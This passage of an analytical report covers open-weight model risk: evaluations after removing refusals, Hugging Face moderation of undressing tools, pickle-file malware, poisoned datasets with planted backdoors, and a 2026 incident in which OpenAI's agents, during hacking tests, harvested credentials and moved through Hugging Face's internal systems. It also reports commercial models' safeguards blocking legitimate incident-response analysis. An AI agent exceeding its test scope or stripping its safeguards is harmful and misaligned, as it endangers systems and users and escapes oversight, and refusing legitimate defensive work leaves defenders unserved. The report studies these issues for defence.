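Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.AI and does not publish its own weights, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. Vonk also notes that CAISI and Anthropic both tested the American models with their safeguards off. The public can't use those versions. Anthropic's main conclusion is that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people. That conclusion therefore depends mostly on how easily the released model's refusals could be removed, for which Anthropic has good evidence. Anthropic adds that defenders can use the same abilities.

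### Can small developers afford such tests?

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open-weight ones. They recommend a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and review how developers evaluated those released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all of the first four approaches, and most met none.

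Developers may be neglecting something important, or the standard may be more than many of them can afford, and both are probably partly true. OpenAI had its own training system, specialist datasets and a biosecurity partner. For one of its biology tests, experts wrote out more than 100 laboratory procedures from their own experience, and 12 people with doctorates answered the questions to provide a human score. A university group couldn't do this for every model it publishes.

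*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to decide how much evaluation regulators may require of developers. An evaluation has to be informative enough to be worth doing, and if two are equally effective, the regulator should prefer the less burdensome. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the 2026 paper, published a summary titled *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which counts computing, development work and disruption to a company's systems among the burdens.

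By that standard, nearly every developer of a new language model can afford to remove its refusals and test it again. Dombrowski and colleagues' software is free and can handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100 processors. Anthropic's $4,400 figure was for a model of about 700 billion parameters, and the laboratory with the 8-billion-parameter model would need far less computing.

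The laboratory could then compare the altered model with the best available open-weight models, with their refusals also removed. If its own model is far behind in every dangerous subject, a determined abuser would do better to start from one of the others, and the laboratory has little reason to pay for malicious fine-tuning tests in biology or hacking. If the model is close to the best or ahead of it, these more expensive tests are worth the money, and a developer able to train such a model can usually afford them. Specialised models are an exception. A small model trained on virus genomes might be poor at everything else and still be the most dangerous one available in its field, so its developer needs expert tests even on a small budget.

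Someone who publishes a derivative model needs to do even less. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, for example, teaches a model nothing about weapons, so the original laboratory's worst-case results still roughly apply. The publisher should still check whether fine-tuning has accidentally damaged the model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can simulate this damage with sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples.

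### What the tests miss

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its weights are published. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss only a basic browser and a command line, but they cite earlier work in which models hacked better with software that tracked their progress and passed parts of the job to other copies of the model. Better software might correct many of gpt-oss's failures, which came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, without any change to the weights. More time also helps. In a timed test by Z.AI, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six.

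Fine-tuning can improve a model's capabilities even more. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) quotes Z.AI's announcement that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of building attacks, and that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training on top of the base model. In another of Anthropic's tests, which asked for complete control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 on none.

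OpenAI had found a year earlier that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but that result covered only one model, a few hundred puzzles and the methods of the time. Z.AI's experience shows that it doesn't hold generally. Most criminals couldn't repeat what Z.AI did, because few have a comparable staff or computing budget, but a rival laboratory or a government might. A worst-case estimate for GLM-5.2 that assumed a small attacker could have been right about criminals in June and still have missed what the same base model could do by August.

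Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in an evaluation by Irregular. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled parts of the original code from memory, which could help it notice what had changed. The model would not have that advantage if an attacker used it to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Cutting off internet access during a test doesn't solve the problem, because the code is already in the weights.

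The worst case is harder to estimate when models can be combined. An abuser might split a harmful project into questions that look innocent one at a time, put the difficult ones to a strong closed model, and use an open model without refusals for the rest. OpenAI's choice of a version of o3 that never refuses partly allows for this. But the researchers tested gpt-oss and o3 separately, and they list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have given better results. Two models that each fall below a danger threshold could exceed it together. A developer could test its model alongside the best ones available at release, but people will still have the weights when better models come out.

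## What can a hosting platform see, restrict and remove?

Anyone can download an altered model from Hugging Face or, if someone has built a Space for it, use it in the browser. The platform can therefore still act on a model after its developer has lost control of the weights. How much it can do depends on whether it only stores the model or also runs it.

Hugging Face can inspect everything in a hosted model's repository, including the name, model card, tags, weights and any example images. It can count downloads, but it can't see what people do with their copies.

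A Space runs on Hugging Face's machines, often for free. A visitor might, for example, upload a photo with a typed instruction and get back an edited picture. Hugging Face can read the Space's code and stop the Space at any time. The Space's author can record what visitors submit. Whether Hugging Face can also read these submissions depends on how it has built the system.

When the voice-cloning company in the earlier example published its weights, it lost the checks that had stopped nine in ten frauds. In a Space, users again reach the model through an operator, who could restore such checks.

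### Rules, reports and removals

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows, and any sexual content involving minors. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the policy also forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The word "designed" is open to interpretation, because many general-purpose models can do these things without having been built for them.

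Hugging Face seems to rely heavily on other people to find violations. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of hosted models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, including one based on a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. After the journalists sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools explicitly meant for making fake nudes of senior American politicians.

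Removals have been inconsistent as well. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

When the platform removes a Space, nobody can use it any longer, although someone may be able to rebuild it from the same model. Removing a stored file stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies, which people can upload again. In 2025, for example, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users then uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

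The platform could also take milder steps, such as requiring gated access for some kinds of model, which would put off casual users and leave a record of the first recipients. It could leave a tool up but stop showing it in search results and rankings. Labels are less reliable. Publishers can tag a Space as "not safe for work", which warns people who would rather avoid it, but AI Forensics found that a simple search for that tag returned tools that undress people in photos. The non-profit also found posts on the platform that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

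Hugging Face acknowledged in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness comes with less control over risk, and that models are hard to moderate because they change so quickly.

### Can the platform warn people who already have a file?

A hosting platform that discovers a problem with a file can warn the people who downloaded it only if it knows who they are. If the download was gated, the publisher or the platform could write to the people who gave their details. Anyone can download from an ungated repository without an account, so the platform has no reliable way to reach those people. It can leave a notice on the old page, but people will see it only if they return. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has a procedure for warning even the people it could identify.

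The platform could also contact people who have published derivatives, since many model cards name the model they started from. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, studied these links between models for the French data protection authority, which is interested in them because someone may need to find the models trained on a dataset that contains personal information. Warnings based on model cards would miss derivatives whose publishers never named the original, and all private copies. When LAION withdrew its dataset, it could only appeal publicly to everyone who had a copy.

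### The AI Forensics audit of Spaces

AI Forensics published an audit of non-consensual intimate imagery on Spaces on 28 July 2026, meaning nude or sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined whether Spaces contain safeguards, whether the models behind them will undress a person in a photo, and what visitors ask for.

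#### The code and the models

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3%, or about 15, contained code to check the output, and none checked the instructions or pictures that users submitted. The Spaces that checked output typically used a ready-made component that returns an error message if the finished image looks sexually explicit.

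The audit's 3% counted checks that the Spaces' authors had written, but The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* took it to mean that Hugging Face enforces its policy on 3% of the tools. If Hugging Face's staff take down a Space after a complaint, the removal won't show up in the code of the remaining Spaces. The language model may also have misread some of the code, and a Space that sends its requests to an outside company could rely on that company's filter.

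A missing filter would matter little if the models couldn't make such images. The researchers therefore took the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress the person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture, so that no real person would be harmed, and a single plainly worded instruction without any tricks. Seven of the nine models complied. (Some press reports say that the researchers tested nine Spaces.)

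One instruction per model is a weak test, but a more thorough one could only have raised the number of models that complied. An abuser would try several wordings, and the other two models might have complied with one of them.

#### What visitors asked for

Nobody had published a collection of real requests to Spaces, so the researchers made one. They ran their own image-editing Spaces on the platform for a week. Nothing about these Spaces suggested a sexual purpose, and a notice asked users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. The researchers kept no names, accounts or network addresses.

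After removing duplicates they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A second AI model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The audit gives percentages, from which the approximate numbers follow:

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
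| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, such as a celebrity. The other requests were for ordinary editing, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

#### How far the figures can be trusted

The 73% applies to a few image-editing Spaces over one week. Hugging Face has about 1.5 million Spaces, and most of its users never open an image editor, so the figure does not describe the platform as a whole.

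The sexual share is also a share of requests, not people. The researchers couldn't count people because they had deliberately recorded nothing that would identify anyone. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing exact duplicates doesn't remove rewordings. If people who wanted a nude picture tried more often than people who wanted to restore a photo of their grandparents, the sexual share would be too high.

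Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't marketed their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable when comparing them with Spaces that are marketed that way. But the share of sexual use could be lower on a well-known image editor that works properly, because it probably has more ordinary users than a new one that always fails.

The audit also couldn't establish how many of the people in the pictures were real. Some may have been AI-generated, in which case there was no one whose consent was needed. The figure for minors depends on an AI model's estimates of age. But even if the model was wrong about half of the 53 requests, about 26 requests in one week were to sexualise children, on Spaces that nobody had advertised. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the audit is good evidence that sexualising pictures of people is a common use of image-editing Spaces.

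The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. They acknowledged that publicity might lead more abusers to the tools, but thought silence would do more harm because so many people were already using them. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police portal for reporting illegal content.

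### What had changed since *Deepfakes on Demand*

An earlier study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), looked at the platform's other role, storing files. Until recently, someone who wanted realistic fake images of a particular woman would usually fine-tune an image generator on photos of her. The study found that this could take as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and a good home computer. Many people then published their fine-tuned models for others to download.

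The researchers counted these models from their names, tags and descriptions, without generating any images. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Some of the women were not celebrities in any ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues compared the two platforms by hand-labelling the derivatives of two popular families of image generator, excluding those with very few downloads. The table shows how many of these derivatives were meant to depict an identifiable person.

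| Family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these models depicted women. The researchers found no mention of consent in any of the model cards they examined.

Hugging Face had far fewer of these models, and its rules were stricter. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as forbidding models of identifiable people without their consent, whereas Civitai's policy at the time mainly restricted the example images on a model's page. The stricter rule may have helped, but Civitai specialised in image generation and would have attracted more of these models anyway. Hugging Face still hosted nearly 200 of them, and the researchers concluded that its enforcement might be mostly reactive.

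Civitai had done better with a narrower rule against models that produce photorealistic images of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no such models on the site, though some uploaders may have disguised theirs. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models tailored to child abuse images. A platform that looks for forbidden models before anyone complains can apparently keep out most of the obvious ones.

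Person-specific models are comparatively easy to find because their publishers usually name the person, so a moderator could find many with a text search, as the researchers did. The models in the AI Forensics audit are harder to deal with. They are general image editors with nothing suspicious in their names, and they can undress anyone whose photo a user uploads. The user no longer needs 20 photos or has to train a model. This may also explain why so many requests in the audit concerned people who were not famous. People who publish models for download tend to choose someone well known, while a person using an image editor can choose anyone they have a photo of, such as a classmate.

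Searching names and descriptions would therefore have caught much of the problem in 2024 but would miss a lot of it now. Someone has to test a general image editor to find out what it will do.

### Is it technically impossible to filter requests?

Two days after the audit came out, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter, published by the committee (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), includes the company's response to the findings, which WIRED had reported. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible.

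Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried either measure and, if so, what had prevented it. She also asked how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making such images, how many it had removed, who was responsible for preventing misuse of a Space, and how a victim could report a Space. The deadline for a reply was 20 August 2026. Neither Hugging Face nor the committee appears to have published one.

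The company's claim is correct for stored files, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach Hugging Face. The platform could still test the model before or after publishing it, and refuse to host it.

Spaces are different because Hugging Face supplies the computing. But every author writes a different program, so there is no single place where the platform could insert a filter and be sure it would work for all of them. One Space might take a photo and a sentence, another a drawing and three sliders, and a third might send everything to an outside service.

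AI Forensics responded to this argument in August with a working prototype. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, pointed out that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, or about 46, used Gradio, a common toolkit for building AI demos. Another program can operate almost any Gradio Space automatically. A test based on their method would work like this:

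1. Send the Space a picture of a clothed person and an instruction to undress them.
2. Check the result for nudity or sexual content with existing image-recognition software.
3. Compare the face in the result with the face in the original picture.
4. If the result is sexual and the face still matches, flag the Space as capable of making intimate images of real people.

The third step is needed because explicit images can be legitimate, such as those of an invented person, which violate nobody's consent. But a tool that preserves the face in a photo can be used against anyone whose photo is available.

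The researchers ran the prototype and found several such Spaces. They acknowledged that it wouldn't work on every Space, that any threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, and that it would miss tools that make images of celebrities without a photo. They didn't report how often it misses Spaces or wrongly flags them. The prototype also can't detect consent, since the same tool can undress strangers or be used by people editing their own pictures.

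Hugging Face said that it couldn't filter every request. The AI Forensics prototype doesn't quite contradict this, since it showed only that most popular Spaces can be tested. But testing may be enough to address much of the problem. If a Space fails, the platform can tell its author to add a filter and take the Space down if the author refuses. It could start with the most popular Spaces, where most of the misuse probably happens, and retest them whenever their code changes.

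#### How well a simple filter would work

One suitable filter is Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02*, a small model that estimates whether an image-editing instruction is a request to undress or sexualise someone. It appears to come from the company's ethics team, since Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's principal ethicist, has worked on another project under the same account. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, which describes an earlier version, says the aim was a minimal safeguard that anyone could add to a demo without much extra computing. That version was also partly a response to new rules, including the EU's, for those who deploy such tools.

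In a test on 980 plainly worded instructions, of which 70 were abusive, the newer filter caught 60 of the 70 at one typical setting. It wrongly flagged nine of the 910 harmless ones. We can apply those rates to the week of requests that AI Forensics collected, assuming the same accuracy:

- Abusive requests caught: 655 × 60/70 ≈ 561
- Abusive requests missed: 655 × 10/70 ≈ 94
- Other requests wrongly flagged: 426 × 9/910 ≈ 4

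The filter would do worse in practice, because it works only in English and the requests came in 33 languages. It also misses more when users disguise their wording. Across 35 kinds of disguise, it typically caught about 73% of abusive instructions. People can also try again after a request fails, so blocking six requests in seven would stop fewer than six in seven people. The developers recommend using the filter to flag requests for human review rather than to block them automatically.

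The audited Spaces had no filter. Even one with these faults would be much better than none, because many people will give up when a plain request is refused. Someone could copy a Space and delete the filter, but if the copy also ran on Hugging Face, the platform could find it with the same test. There is no sign so far that Hugging Face requires Spaces to use this filter or any other.

#### Whose job it is

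Defenders of the platform argue more generally, The Next Web reports, that a repository is not a nudification service. They say Hugging Face doesn't build the tools or sell them for that purpose, and that anyone who blames it for what users do would also have to blame GitHub and every cloud company. They think safeguards belong in the model and in the law.

That argument is strong for stored files, because Hugging Face has little control over how people use them. It is weaker for Spaces, where the company runs the program that makes the image on its own machines and can switch it off. Safeguards in the model can't be relied on either, since seven of the nine models in the audit complied with a plain request. Even if a developer adds a refusal, someone can fine-tune it away and publish the result.

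### Models with their safeguards removed

People already commonly remove safeguards from language models. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having their safeguards removed, and that many were still there. The July total is about 0.2% of the models on the platform. It leaves out altered models that their publishers did not tag this way, and it may include many copies of the same model in different sizes.

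In early October the company took down one of them, a version of a leading open-weight model that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. The same publisher still had other altered models on the site, including another version of the same original, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other publishers continued to advertise models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that one and left the others.

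The description may explain why the platform removed this model, since the policy forbids models designed for unauthorised access and the publisher had stated that purpose. But a rule that depends on descriptions is easy to get around, because changing "for hacking" to "unrestricted" leaves the model's abilities the same. Hawkins and colleagues found that publishers on Civitai could similarly stay within the rules by hinting at a sexual purpose instead of stating it.

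#### The case for hosting them

People can have reasons other than crime for removing a model's refusals. The developer of a popular tool for doing this told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He regards the safeguards as censorship. People in security work may want such models because ordinary ones sometimes refuse to help them study attacks.

Researchers also need models whose refusals have been removed. Public copies save a developer some work when it compares its new model with them. Open hosting also lets the original developers see what people are doing to their models. If Hugging Face removed every altered version, people would move many of them to sites that nobody monitors.

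A ban would also do little to stop capable criminals, who can make their own altered versions cheaply.

#### The case against

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from distributing models with the safeguards already removed to everyone without restriction, and he called the platform "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called the altered models "certainly problematic". He may still be right even though he has a commercial interest in the threat, since his company sells protection against cyberattacks.

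Woodward's point concerns people who couldn't alter a model themselves or wouldn't bother to. Hugging Face lets them download an altered one instead. How much this matters depends on what they can then do with it. When open-weight models were poor at hacking, an unrestricted one gave an unskilled person little help. As models need less help to build a working attack, removing the altered versions from an easy-to-find website prevents more harm, even though experts can get round the removal.

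Specialists are divided too. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research showed that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Hugging Face could keep hosting the weaker models openly. Instead of removing altered versions of the most capable models, it could require gated access, with a check on who is asking. Researchers and security staff could still get them after a delay. Copies would still leak, but someone without skills or contacts would have to look harder for one. The platform would also need to decide which models count as most capable, based on tests instead of the publisher's description.

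## How can the platform itself be attacked, and who can respond?

Hugging Face accepts files from almost anyone, and some kinds of file can run malicious code on the computer that opens them, regardless of what the model can do. A spelling checker could come in a file that also steals passwords, and an assessor who looked only at the checker's corrections would find nothing wrong. Hugging Face also processes uploads on its own machines, so an attacker can use a file to break into the platform itself.

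### How a model file can run a program

Many developers save their models with pickle, a method built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include fetching and running a Python function. Developers use this to restore complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run a function that takes control of the computer as soon as someone loads the file, before they use the model.

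The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only data, with no instructions for the loading software to follow. But pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with over 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The publishers included IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's files had 7.2 million downloads a month. A user who refused all pickle files would therefore have to give up some reputable models.

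As a compromise, restricted loaders open a pickle file but run only the functions on an approved list. One of them, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in a test by its developers, and a user whose model won't load may switch the restriction off.

Safetensors also protects only the weights, but a repository can contain ordinary Python programs. The news site Glitchwire reported in 2026 that a fake OpenAI model carrying malware had reached the top of Hugging Face's rankings.

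### How well scanning works

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the result as a label. One of its scanners, PickleScan, reads a pickle file without running it and checks for functions on a list of those known to be dangerous. It can miss an attack that uses an unlisted function, and it can raise a false alarm when a harmless model uses a listed one.

In the best recent measurement of malicious models, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 models from three platforms on a monitored machine and recorded what each one tried to do. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face (about one in 2,600). The free scanner PickleScan detected 23 of the 41 (56%), and ModelScan, also free, detected 12.

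Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been experiments by security researchers. One of the two let an attacker control the computer that loaded it. It was on the site for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the platform's scanners detected it. Its page described a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes.

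The true number of malicious models is probably higher than 41, because running a model reveals only what it does during the test. Ali and Case also ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. Of the 565 alarms, 557 were false and eight were real. Their own system had found five of those eight.

With so few malicious files, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless models they gave it. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 pickle files, of which 400 are malicious. That is roughly what Ali and Case's count implies if one upload in ten uses pickle. Combining the error rates from the two studies gives:

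- Malicious files caught: 400 × 0.56 = 224
- Harmless files flagged: 99,600 × 0.25 = 24,900

Staff would have to review more than 100 false alarms for each real one. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, flagged only 0.7% of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones in their collection. At those rates, it would catch all 400 malicious files and raise about 700 false alarms, few enough for a platform to review. But Qin and colleagues assembled the collection themselves, and attackers have not yet had a reason to look for ways to evade DITTO.

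A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1* (August 2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues tested three scanners on artificial files whose contents they knew. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 groups of files. The other two scanners flagged nearly all the harmless files they judged. Lan and colleagues point out that such warnings can still be useful, because the files did contain features an attacker could use.

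A platform can endanger users if it treats a file as safe when its scanners have returned no result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labeled malicious test files "Safe" when the accurate label would have been "Not checked," because none of its scanners could read the file format.

Another way to check a file is to run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data, as Ali and Case did. Their system took about 12 seconds for a typical model, and one machine could have tested all 105,000 Hugging Face models in around three weeks, not counting download time. It detected only 47 of the 84 malicious files in an older collection. This was mainly because many of the files it missed did nothing worse than print a message, but also because four targeted Windows and the test machine ran Linux. Ali and Case recommend both reading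 and running files.

### Poisoned datasets

A dataset can do harm without running any code. Someone could plant a backdoor in models trained on it by adding rows in which a wrong answer always follows a certain phrase. A scanner that checks for dangerous functions won't detect these rows, since they contain only ordinary text.

theguptalog (2026), a personal blog, describes such a case. The blogger writes that Hugging Face removed a poisoned dataset within 48 hours of a report in April 2026, but replied that it had no mechanism for notifying the 2,400 people who had downloaded it. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account. If it is right, people who trained models on the dataset may still not know that anything is wrong with them.

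### The intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's data-processing machines run the attacker's code. Over a weekend, the agent collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected computers). It accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used.

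Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and reported that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. It closed the route the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent opened five customer datasets whose names suggested that they held problems and solutions for a test of hacking ability. The agent also read some technical records of searches and reached the systems that hold the company's own source code.

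The number of customer datasets is therefore a poor measure of how far the agent got, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out. "No evidence of tampering" means that the investigators found no sign of changes in the records they had, but the agent may still have had the power to make changes. Outsiders who downloaded a model before the attack can check for some tampering themselves by comparing their copy with the one now on the site.

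On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had carried out the attack while the company was testing their hacking ability. Clément Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

None of the models responsible was open-weight, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessment done just before a model's release would have come too late to prevent this attack.

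### Investigating with an open-weight model

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attacker's log. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, never left Hugging Face.

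This is good evidence that safeguards on commercial models can obstruct urgent defensive work. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the investigation, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

But the case doesn't prove that defenders need open weights. A provider can give vetted security teams access to a model that refuses less, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it might have been able to use a closed model, but it would still have had to send the evidence to another company. Hugging Face hasn't named the providers it tried. If OpenAI had been one of them, it would have received the logs before either company knew that OpenAI's models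 were responsible.

Running a model privately takes money and preparation. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take ten H100 processors, which would cost $250,000 at the early 2025 price. A smaller company could rent the machines, but it would need to have chosen and tested a model before the attack, as Hugging Face advises defenders to do.

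One incident also cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, who can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face did not publish a comparison of GLM-5.2 with a closed model that did not refuse the work, or with a smaller open model that more companies could afford.

Hugging Face has an interest in the lesson people draw from the incident, since its business depends on open models. Four days after the disclosure, a guide on its site urged businesses to set up an open model for defence (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*). When OpenAI admitted responsibility, Delangue said that the incident supported Hugging Face's long-held belief in solving AI safety in the open. The disclosure was more careful, stating that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and that the company didn't yet know whether the attacker was using a closed or an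 open model.

Other defenders also benefited from Hugging Face's published account of the attack. In a post, the security company Elastic listed which of its existing detection rules applied to each stage Hugging Face described. Elastic sells those rules, so the post is partly advertising, but anyone can compare it with Hugging Face's account.

### What depending on one platform means

Hugging Face found no altered public files after the July attack, but a rough calculation shows what was at stake. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agent was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Had it replaced the most popular pickle file in Qin and colleagues' sample for that long, the number of downloads affected would have been:

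7,200,000 ÷ 30 × 2.5 = 600,000

Fewer than 600,000 people would have been affected, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. But many companies would have received the bad file without doing anything unusual, and a pickle file could then have run malicious code on their machines. With a safetensors file, an intruder could not have run code this way but could have swapped in weights containing a backdoor, which the scanners described above don't look for.

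An attacker who steals a publisher's access token can change that publisher's models without breaking into the whole platform, if the token has permission to upload. Access tokens are a kind of password that publishers' programs use to upload new versions. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

People who build on the platform's files can protect themselves by keeping their own copies. The developer of the customer-service model, for example, could save the version of the 8-billion-parameter model that it tested, along with a digital fingerprint of the file. If a later download doesn't match the fingerprint, the file has changed. The developer should store the fingerprint somewhere other than Hugging Face, since an intruder who can replace a file there may be able to replace its published fingerprint too. These steps don't help if the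 saved version was already malicious.

Private copies also reduce the harm if the platform goes offline or its owner, which may soon be Nvidia, restricts a model. People can keep working and republish the model elsewhere if someone has kept a copy they know to be clean.

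## What did Hugging Face ask of the US risk framework, and what did it get?

Anyone who builds on a downloaded model takes on risks that someone else introduced. The main US government guide to handling such risks is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the US standards agency, wrote it for voluntary use by organisations of every size and sector.

NIST groups the work into four functions. For the developer of the customer-service model, they might look like this:

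- Govern: the company decides who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model from an outside supplier fails.
- Map: it writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: it tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: it decides which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and plans how to respond when something goes wrong.

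Governing continues throughout. Companies can carry out the other three functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with mapping. The four functions break down into 72 desired outcomes, and a company with few staff can choose among them.

NIST published the second draft of its framework in August 2022 and invited comments. Hugging Face sent recommendations based on its experience of "characterizing risks of systems as an open platform". Irene Solaiman, who devised the release scale described earlier, signed them with her colleague Yacine Jernite.

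Comparing the final text with the draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), shows what changed but not who persuaded NIST to change it, because other people commented on the same passages. For instance, a reviewer at the consultancy Avanade suggested that a sentence about suppliers' "metrics and methodologies" should specify risk metrics, and the final version does.

### Sharing tests of common models

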